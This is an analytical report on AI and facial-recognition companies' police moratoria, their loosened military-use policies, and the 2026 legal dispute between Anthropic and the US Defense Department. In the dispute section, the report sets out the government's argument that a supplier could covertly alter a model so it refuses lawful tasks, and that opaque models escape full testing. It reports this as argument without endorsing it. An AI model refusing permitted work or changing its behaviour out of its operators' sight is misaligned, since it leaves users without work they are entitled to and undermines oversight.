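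Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face against a gallery of known people, which is what a detective needs. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged the difference and called for similar tests of identification. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match is much closer to the error that could lead police to arrest the wrong person.

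In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined whether publicly naming companies had made them improve. In August 2018 they ran the same portraits through new versions of the three programs and through programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest group error rates.

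| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first study had released new versions within seven months. Amazon's system, by contrast, misclassified almost a third of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. These results are consistent with publicity driving improvement but do not prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too.

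Amazon disputed the results for its product, and IBM's own version of the test gave an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, while the researchers counted every answer. IBM's method is fairer if customers discard low-confidence answers, but a police force may not. The figures describe software from 2017 and 2018 and do not show how current systems perform.

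The studies don't explain the moratoria in any simple way, because they pushed companies to fix their products rather than withdraw them. Microsoft had almost closed its accuracy gap by August 2018, so if accuracy had been its main concern, it would have had less reason to refuse police sales in 2020 than two years earlier. None of the three companies cited error rates as its reason. IBM and Microsoft cited racial profiling, mass surveillance and human rights, concerns that even error-free software would raise.

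The research had more influence through the people who used it. Shareholders who asked Amazon to stop selling to police cited *Gender Shades*, and so did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to the FBI and other agencies about facial recognition. Harris was also one of the five people IBM addressed its letter to.

Even so, Amazon had held out. The ACLU had revealed in 2018 that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police and had campaigned against it ever since (ACLU, 2020). Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud division, had defended the sales, saying that the vast majority of police departments followed Amazon's guidance and that the company would cut off any that used the product irresponsibly, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. The moratorium came 16 days after Floyd's death. The protests seem the most likely trigger, though Pisani's *Amazon Halts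 Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (2020) noted that the company didn't say why it had acted then. Bernoff suspects that IBM, too, had a practical motive alongside the moral one, since it would no longer risk lawsuits and boycotts over systems that police might abuse.

### Amazon's moratorium after the first year

Amazon's one-year moratorium was nearly over in May 2021, and there was still no federal law governing the technology. On 18 May, Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", again without giving a reason (Dastin, 2021, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*). Activists had asked that month for a permanent ban. On the day of the extension, the ACLU (2021) argued that police use posed the same threats as it had a year earlier.

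Amazon's restriction is still in the service terms of AWS, its cloud division, as updated in May 2026, but it is narrower than the June 2020 announcement suggested. Amazon had announced a halt to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Under the service terms, police departments may not use one feature of Rekognition, face comparison, "in connection with criminal investigations", but they may use it to find missing persons.

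Amazon's terms apparently limited the moratorium to criminal investigations from the month it began. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the wording through archived copies of the terms. A copy from 24 June 2020 didn't mention the moratorium, and the limit was there two days later. Amazon can fairly say that its contractual rule hasn't changed since that month, but people who read only the announcement would have thought the company had promised more. The exception for missing persons is sensible, though, because a police officer looking for a lost child has as good a claim to the software as Thorn does.

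The FBI tested how far the moratorium reached. In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the bureau was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition. The project, called Tyr, would customise the tool to search lawfully acquired images for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information".

None of this necessarily involves matching faces. Customers need separate permission for each Rekognition function, and the one that labels a gun or a car does not return information about anyone's face. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether the company had blocked the FBI's access to the face functions. An Amazon spokesperson replied that nothing in the Justice Department's disclosure indicated a violation and that any suggestion the company had relaxed the moratorium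 was "false". The FBI declined to comment. Amazon's reply is equally consistent with the FBI having no access to face matching or having access because the moratorium doesn't apply to it.

Amazon's service terms suggest the second possibility but do not settle it. The moratorium applies to "police departments", a term the relevant clause does not define. Separate rules cover the use of face comparison in criminal investigations by a "Law Enforcement Agency", defined as a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Those rules would rarely apply if the moratorium covered all such agencies. AWS also gives an FBI statement as an example of how an agency might tell the public about its use of facial recognition.

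Amazon's terms place four requirements on an agency that uses facial recognition. If an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must independently review the evidence before anyone acts on the identification. The agency must train its staff. It needs a court order or other independent review to keep a particular person under sustained surveillance, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm. It must also publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. A legislature could reasonably enact all four requirements. But as contract terms, they depend on Amazon to enforce them, and an outsider could easily check only the public disclosure.

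Critics have also questioned whether Amazon kept its promise abroad. Unlike Smith, Amazon announced no geographical limit, and its executives say the moratorium applies worldwide. Charles Forrest, a former employee who sued the company in Britain, alleged that it had sold Rekognition services to British police. Amazon denies letting police use the face comparison feature, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

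Shareholders, like reporters, have struggled to get a full account of Amazon's government sales. The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked Amazon's board to report on any mismatch between the company's responsible AI policies and its sales of AI and cloud services, especially to the Israeli military and the US Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Amazon planned to keep the proposal from a vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

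### IBM's contract with the Home Office

The dispute over IBM's promise is about whether it covered all facial recognition or only general-purpose software. In June 2020 The Verge reported that IBM would no longer "offer, develop, or research" facial recognition, in a story excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020). But in Krishna's letter, IBM gave up only its general-purpose software. IBM also called for American export controls to keep foreign governments from using facial recognition to suppress dissent.

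Three years later IBM won a contract to build a biometrics system for the British government. The Home Office (2023), the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, published the award notice on 21 July 2023 and later corrected the contract's value from £65.6 million to £54.7 million. *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, by The Verge and the British newsroom Liberty Investigates, reported that the platform would include face matching for immigration and law enforcement officials. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of being willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract.

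Officials will use the platform for visas, asylum claims, passports and border control, and in criminal justice for purposes such as bail, police vetting and identifying victims, according to UKAuthority's *Home Office picks IBM for biometrics matcher*. It will match fingerprints and DNA as well as faces. The contract runs for five years, with an option for three more. Biometric Update's *UK awards $84.4M biometric platform tender to IBM* notes that IBM also won a £7 million contract to work on a national police database in 2020, the year of Krishna's letter.

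Whether IBM broke its word depends on which part of its letter counts as the promise. "General purpose" software most naturally means a ready-made service that any customer can rent for any use, which would not include a system built for one ministry. But IBM also said that it would not condone mass surveillance with anyone's technology. According to Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*, critics objected to "one-to-many" matching, in which a computer compares one face with a whole database. This is more intrusive than checking a traveller against their own passport photograph, but it is very different from scanning a crowd, and most of the uses that UKAuthority lists concern a person officials are already dealing with.

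The literal reading favours IBM, but it depends on a phrase that Krishna never defined, and nobody outside the company could rule on what it meant.

### How much police use changed

Microsoft's pledge did not end any existing police use, though it may have prevented some later sales. Before the pledge, an internal committee had already reviewed sensitive sales and rejected some using criteria that Microsoft kept private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). IBM's effect is harder to judge because it is unclear how many police forces used its software. Amazon certainly had police customers, so any immediate drop in police use that the three companies caused was probably due mostly to Amazon.

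The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, responded to Amazon's moratorium by suspending facial recognition altogether, which was more than Amazon had required. The moratorium may not deserve the credit, because a sheriff might well have stopped in June 2020 without any prompting from Amazon. The suspension also meant that deputies lost a tool they had relied on to identify suspects.

Other police forces could turn to specialist suppliers or to Clearview AI, a start-up that built its database by copying photographs from the public web. Amazon's refusal reduced face matching only to the extent that police did not switch to these firms.

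Local bans make the effect even harder to isolate, because by late 2020 police in San Francisco and Portland would have been barred from using face matching even without Amazon's moratorium. A fair test would compare police departments that used Rekognition with similar departments that used another supplier, in places without a ban, before and after June 2020. The protests could still distort the result, because they were larger in some cities than in others and may have made some police chiefs more cautious.

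The moratoria did change the public argument. Dastin judged that Amazon's moratorium carried weight because the company had been a prominent defender of the technology. Three large companies had now said publicly that police use needed national rules or a national debate, and campaigners could quote them. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid said in July 2020 that it had stopped using facial recognition in its shops, though it may have done so for unrelated reasons.

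Federal agencies have moved the other way. The FBI reported 19 uses of AI in 2024 and 50 in 2025, and the number it classed as law enforcement rose from 15 to 27, according to FedScoop (2026). These uses include facial recognition. The counts are a poor measure of how much the FBI uses the technology, since one project might run a million searches and another none, and many of the 50 may not involve faces. But they do show that the bureau was still interested in such tools after the 2020 moratoria.

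Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that outsiders have little insight into the quality of the AI the FBI is using. Outsiders had more insight into at least some products in 2018, when Buolamwini and Gebru could test Microsoft's and IBM's programs because both companies sold them online to any developer. IBM has since shut down its service. If a police force has replaced such a product with one sold only to governments, researchers cannot repeat the experiment without the supplier's help or a government test like the one in 2019.

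## Why have AI companies loosened their military-use clauses?

Amazon's police moratorium has lasted six years, at least as written in its service terms, but limits on military use have not lasted as well. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each relaxed such a limit, although no statute had replaced it. They did so either by deleting wording or by exempting chosen governments from a ban that stayed in the text.

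The most likely explanation is that the companies came to want governments as customers, and that each company's change reduced the reputational risk for the next. The Pentagon's awards of up to $200 million each came in July 2025, too late to have prompted any of the four changes. The companies cite national security, which helps explain which users they allowed. Staff protest matters mainly at Google, where it had led to the original limit.

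### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

In September 2017 Google won part of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later gave its name to the Maven Smart System. Google's software would help analysts interpret drone footage so the military could aim strikes on the Islamic State more accurately. The company took the work through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and said nothing about it publicly until Gizmodo and The Intercept reported it in March 2018. Executives played down the contract as worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018).

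More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), demanded that Google cancel Maven and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Microsoft and Amazon were also working on Maven, but the signatories did not accept that as an excuse. They wrote that Google's history and influence set it apart, Global News reported.

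Some Google staff wanted less than a total ban. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI work, supported selling services such as Gmail to the military but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). About a dozen people resigned.

Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that the Project Maven contract would lapse in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). She attributed the decision to the backlash, according to the Gizmodo account summarised in The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract early, but it did not, and it made no promise that day about other military AI work.

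The principles that followed later in June went part of the way. Google said it would not build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

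Google staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google's AI principles instead banned weapons, which arguably still allowed Project Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage helps someone decide what to bomb, but Google could have described its principal purpose as image analysis. The principles also limited only what Google would "design or deploy". They were not contract terms, so no customer had agreed to them, and Google could change them without anyone's consent.

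Google's AI principles did carry some weight at first. In October 2018 Google dropped its bid for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to host the Defense Department's data, as Detrick (2018) reported. The company said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked the clearances for classified work, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. The missing clearances might have kept Google out anyway, so JEDI is weak evidence that it gave up a contract because of its principles. The following year The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated the pledge not to renew its Project Maven contract but appeared to hedge on cutting all ties with the project.

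### How the wording changed

| Date | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Users may not "develop or use weapons" |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | One general policy for all customers | Selected agencies may do "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
| November 2024 | Meta | No use for "military, warfare" or "espionage" | The same words, but US defence agencies and their contractors may use Llama |
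| 4 February 2025 | Google | No "weapons", and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Work must "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law" |
| By January 2026 | Anthropic | Ban on "malicious cyber operations" remains for government users | Military users may carry out offensive cyber operations |
| 20 November 2026 | OpenAI | Human review of automated high-stakes decisions in national security | That rule, plus no national security use "without our review and approval" |

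OpenAI did not announce that it had removed the phrase "military and warfare" from its usage policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change within days. It was part of a general rewrite that the company said was meant to make the page "clearer", and OpenAI's changelog entry for that date doesn't mention the military. The old policy had listed "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new one told users not to harm themselves or others and gave weapons as an example. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use.

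OpenAI has since restored a default ban. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement without its approval. They also forbid work on weapons, including conventional ones. But the company may exempt partners from some rules, case by case and for a stated use, so what an army may do with the model depends mostly on what OpenAI has approved.

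Anthropic loosened its limits by contract and said so publicly. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) let the company tailor restrictions for certain government customers if it judged the safeguards adequate. The first exceptions covered foreign intelligence analysis, which Anthropic said could expose covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action, "opening a window for diplomacy". Bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations would remain.

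The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the military terms also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic could reply that an authorised military operation isn't "malicious", but few readers of the 2024 announcement would have understood the word that way.

Over the same period, Anthropic made its rules for everyone else more detailed. In 2025 it added a section to its public *Usage Policy* listing forbidden kinds of hacking, and the policy now forbids developing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The public policy is therefore a poor guide to the company's military business.

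The court record also shows that Anthropic made a concession in negotiation. In the autumn of 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but refused to give up its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in the military terms from the start.

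Meta opened Llama to military users without changing its policy's wording. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids military uses, under a heading about activities that risk death or injury. In November 2024, Meta's president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. One partner, Scale AI, was adapting the model for planning operations and finding adversaries' weak points. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already had it.

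Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, issued in 2025 after the first of these announcements, repeats the military ban and contains no exception. An Italian officer who read only the policy would conclude that the army couldn't use the model, and would have to find a company blog post to learn that it could.

Google deleted its whole list of applications it would not pursue, as screenshots of the old page confirmed (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In its place the company promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI* also commits the company to assessing whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles already applied that test to technologies that risked harm in general, but they ruled out weapons whatever the benefits. Since 2025 Google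 has been free to assess a weapons project by the same test as any other.

### Do the explanations fit the timing?

The most obvious explanation is money. Soon after OpenAI's rewrite, Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, pointed out that the narrower rule could let the company into the lucrative defence market. Two researchers pointed The Intercept to Microsoft, a big investor in OpenAI and a major defence contractor that resells OpenAI's software. But the department's July 2025 awards came five months after the last of the four published changes, so only the hope of such contracts could have influenced the wording.

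AI companies already hoped for military revenue in 2018, when Google gave up work it expected to bring in $250 million a year. The agreement Anthropic won in 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years. Money surely mattered, but the size of the contracts doesn't explain why Google tightened its limits in 2018 and loosened them in 2025.

This explanation fits Meta least well, because Meta gives Llama away. An agency that downloads the model and runs it on its own machines pays Meta nothing. Meta may still gain indirectly. Clegg hoped that wide use would help establish American open-source standards, which in practice would be built around models like Llama. By September 2025, Meta was also developing wearable devices for soldiers with the defence company Anduril.

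There is better evidence that the companies changed their terms to fit customers they already had or were close to winning. OpenAI told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was "not clear" whether the old ban allowed this, so the work began before the rule changed. Anthropic made its concessions in late 2025 in response to an explicit demand from the department. Until then its limits do not seem to have hurt it much, because the department had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance and the July award while they were in force.

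The order of events also fits the idea that companies followed their rivals. OpenAI went first, and Anthropic wrote its first exceptions five months later. Late in 2024, Meta opened Llama to military use and Anthropic arranged to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, as *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes. Google, which had made the most famous promise about military use, went last. But no company said it was following another, and a common cause, such as models becoming useful to ordinary defence offices, could have produced the same sequence. Rivals' military work also doesn't always sway a company, since Microsoft's and Amazon's work on Maven didn't keep Google in the project in 2018.

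Rivals probably matter mainly because they make a change easier to defend. Fortune (2026) observed that Google can now argue, as it could not during Project Maven, that other companies have also accepted the Pentagon's terms. Competition can also lead companies to advertise stricter limits. After signing a classified agreement in 2026, OpenAI advertised the agreement as having more guardrails than Anthropic's.

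The companies cite national security. When Google revised its principles, it pointed to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. Meta's Nick Clegg warned that China was racing to develop its own open models. Gizmodo connected Meta's announcement to Chinese military use of Llama. Meta's case is strong on this point, because if a foreign army can download the model and ignore the ban, the ban mostly handicaps the army that obeys it.

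These arguments were not new, however. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, was already comparing the race to adopt AI with the development of nuclear weapons in the 1940s, and Google left Maven anyway. Security arguments better explain the form of some of the changes. A company that wanted only to help democratic governments would presumably write an exception for them and keep the ban for everyone else, which is roughly what Anthropic and Meta did. Google removed its limits on weapons and surveillance without saying which governments it had in mind, so concern for democracies can't fully explain its change.

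The explanation that staff have lost leverage applies mostly to Google. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, traced the deleted limits back to the outcry over Maven. By 2025 Google could drop them without winning over its staff, and Fortune argues that employees' power there has waned since 2018. That explains why Google could make the change, but not why it wanted to. Staff power was limited even at its height. Microsoft employees wrote an open letter against bidding for JEDI in 2018, and Microsoft won the contract the following year.

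Pressure alone doesn't explain why Anthropic has kept its two remaining prohibitions. In September 2025, law enforcement agencies were complaining that the company's limits on surveillance hindered them, and the Trump administration was annoyed, according to a Semafor report summarised in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. Anthropic kept the limits. It also kept its two military prohibitions through the winter's negotiations, refused to drop them when the government issued an ultimatum in February 2026, and offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

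### Are the narrower clauses more precise?

OpenAI's Felix defended the company's 2024 rewrite by saying that its purpose was "to provide clarity" and that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was easy to grasp. On this view, a blanket ban also covers harmless work, so a company either turns away good customers or quietly ignores its own rule. A narrower ban would therefore be more precise and more honest.

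OpenAI replaced its ban on "military and warfare" uses with a ban on using its services to "develop or use weapons." The old wording left it unclear whether a DARPA programmer could use them to look for flaws in open-source code. The new wording plainly allows that, and it also allows an army clerk to process invoices. OpenAI is right to allow both.

If an officer asked the model to rank fifty suspected rocket sites in the order an air force should strike them, OpenAI's old wording would clearly have ruled this out. Under the new wording, the answer depends on whether choosing a target counts as using a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new clause left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" as long as it avoided weapons development in the narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to treat a weapon as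 separate from the command system around it. The rewrite clarified the status of paperwork but made the status of targeting doubtful, which makes the policy worse if the aim is to prevent deaths.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected instead that the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety. Much weapons work is lawful, and language models made too many mistakes to be trusted with it. A company can know that its product is too unreliable for such work when a legislature doesn't, and a ban that follows the law closely makes no use of that knowledge.

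OpenAI eventually addressed the officer's question in principles published in July 2026, which state that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but get closer scrutiny. A person need not approve every action a system takes, as long as people make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on its use. The principles do not distinguish between offence and defence. Campaigners may dislike these positions, but they can now see what they are, which they could not in January 2024.

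The principles also support OpenAI's claim to honesty. Before 2024, the company's page plainly banned military use, but the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. A ban that a company may not intend to enforce misleads the public more than open permission does. However, OpenAI edited the page in January 2024 without announcing the change, which counts against its claim.

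The result is still mixed on precision, because so much depends on individual approvals. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into something like "case law" that will clarify the principles over time. It plans to share those precedents within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, and to announce any resulting changes to the principles. It has not promised to publish the decisions, so an outsider could read the whole policy and still not know whether OpenAI had approved the officer's request.

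## What happens when a government rejects a company's limits?

By early 2026 Anthropic had given up most of the limits in its military terms but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US government rejected both prohibitions. It ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and tried to keep Anthropic out of other companies' government work by designating it a supply chain risk. The Defense Department made the designation under two statutes. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the department on the other.

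### The ultimatum

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 set out an AI strategy for the whole department. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" required "any lawful use" terms in all the department's contracts for AI services. The order applied to every supplier, but Anthropic had been resisting the same demand since the autumn.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the talks in its August judgment, largely from emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's negotiator. The two traded draft wording from early December to early March. On 15 January Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess how the department ran its operations. One of Anthropic's worries about surveillance was that Claude might collect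 more information about Americans than the official using it intended.

The emails were polite, but both sides were also speaking publicly. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

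Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

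Hegseth also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry in the interest of national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This implied that Anthropic was too important to do without, whereas the other threat implied that it was too risky to deal with. The two threats are not strictly contradictory, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts. But forcing Anthropic to keep supplying models would not have made them more trustworthy.

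Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the department obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out.

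A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have stopped a shipbuilder from using Claude to write its marketing brochures. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this part of the order, but Hegseth did not withdraw it.

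Civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons later issued stop-work orders.

The formal findings came after the announcements. On Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, Michael signed a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. On 3 March Hegseth made determinations under both statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received notices the next day, but told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive the § 4713 determination itself until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks,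 and extended the ban to defence companies' contracts with the department.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic learned of its designation. He sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### The two statutes

Congress passed what became § 3252 because it worried that a global electronics industry gave hostile powers a way into military systems. A typical case would be a foreign factory hiding malicious code in a router. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it, or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

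To exclude a supplier, the Secretary of Defense must complete several steps:

1. Consult the department's procurement officials. Under the department's own regulations, they make a joint recommendation that rests on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence.
2. Determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
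3. Notify the relevant committees of Congress, and explain which milder measures the department considered and why they would not do.

The statute does not require the Secretary to hear from the supplier first. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, presumed that Congress was thinking of foreign enemies, who have no right to a hearing under the US Constitution.

An exclusion under § 3252 covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons, and the command of forces, and the equipment contractors supply for those systems. It does not extend to other agencies or to equipment a contractor buys for itself. An aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude for payroll but could not build it into a targeting system.

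Judge Gregory Katsas explained § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit's September 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, described the provision as rarely used.

Section 4713 gives its power to the heads of agencies, not just the Secretary of Defense, and defines risk more broadly than § 3252. The threat may come from "any person", not only an adversary, and the list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". "Manipulate" can describe any deliberate change to how a product works, whether or not it is hostile.

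The broader definition comes with more protection for the supplier. The agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before making the determination. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may act first, but must give notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. The written determination must find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and it must specify which kinds of procurement action the agency may take.

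An agency that rejects a supplier's limits may refuse to contract with the supplier and may bar its own contractors from using the supplier on the agency's work. An aircraft manufacturer under contract with the agency should still be able to use the supplier in its payroll office.

A supplier can challenge a § 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, but Anthropic could challenge the § 3252 designation and the two directives in an ordinary federal trial court. It filed in both courts on 9 March.

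### The government's argument

Commanders need to be confident that the software they build into an operation will do what the operation requires. Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic had undermined that confidence in stages. By his account, it first insisted on terms that constrained the department "beyond what is in the law", then asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for its own public relations, and questioned the use of Claude while forces were in action. He wrote that such terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

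After the government dropped Michael's warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude in the middle of an operation, its remaining concern was about future models. AI systems are opaque, so buyers can't inspect them the way they might inspect an engine. Government lawyers argued that a company that trains a model according to its own values could change the model's behaviour "preemptively and surreptitiously" to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". The department would then discover the change when the model refused a task.

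Two of the three appeals judges took up this point at the hearing on 19 May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it mattered little whether the court considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months, which would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Testing a model before deployment helps, but it can't cover every situation a war might produce.

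The government's lawyers also answered the objection that it could simply have cancelled its contracts. Claude reaches the department inside other companies' products, and the lawyers said ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin found that Michael's memo did not mention this problem, and pointed to a regulation that keeps companies barred from government contracts out of most subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But that regulation exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include much of what Anthropic sells, so the government's argument may have been stronger than Lin allowed.

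Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government and made a similar argument after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

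The argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being malicious. An officer whose software refuses a lawful task has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive. The argument is much weaker when applied to Anthropic's statements to the press, because an officer can't learn from them whether Claude will work.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic replied that it had hidden nothing. Its two prohibitions had always been in the terms that the department's platform partners accepted. The company passed the 18-month vetting for its Top Secret clearance while the prohibitions were in force. Anthropic told the court that the government customers who used Claude had only ever praised its performance.

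Anthropic also argued that the department had enough protection against a bad model, because the department tests each new version with prompts that imitate real tasks and decides when to deploy it. If the department disliked a new version, it could keep the old one or switch suppliers with Anthropic's help.

The government's behaviour was Anthropic's best evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company to keep supplying the military, and a day after the designation, Michael had said a deal was close. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei then discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

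Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. An intelligence agency might trust Mythos to look for software flaws without trusting Claude with a weapon, and the six-month phase-out could reflect how hard it is to replace software during a war. Michael's email is harder to explain, because a signed contract would not have protected the government from a saboteur.

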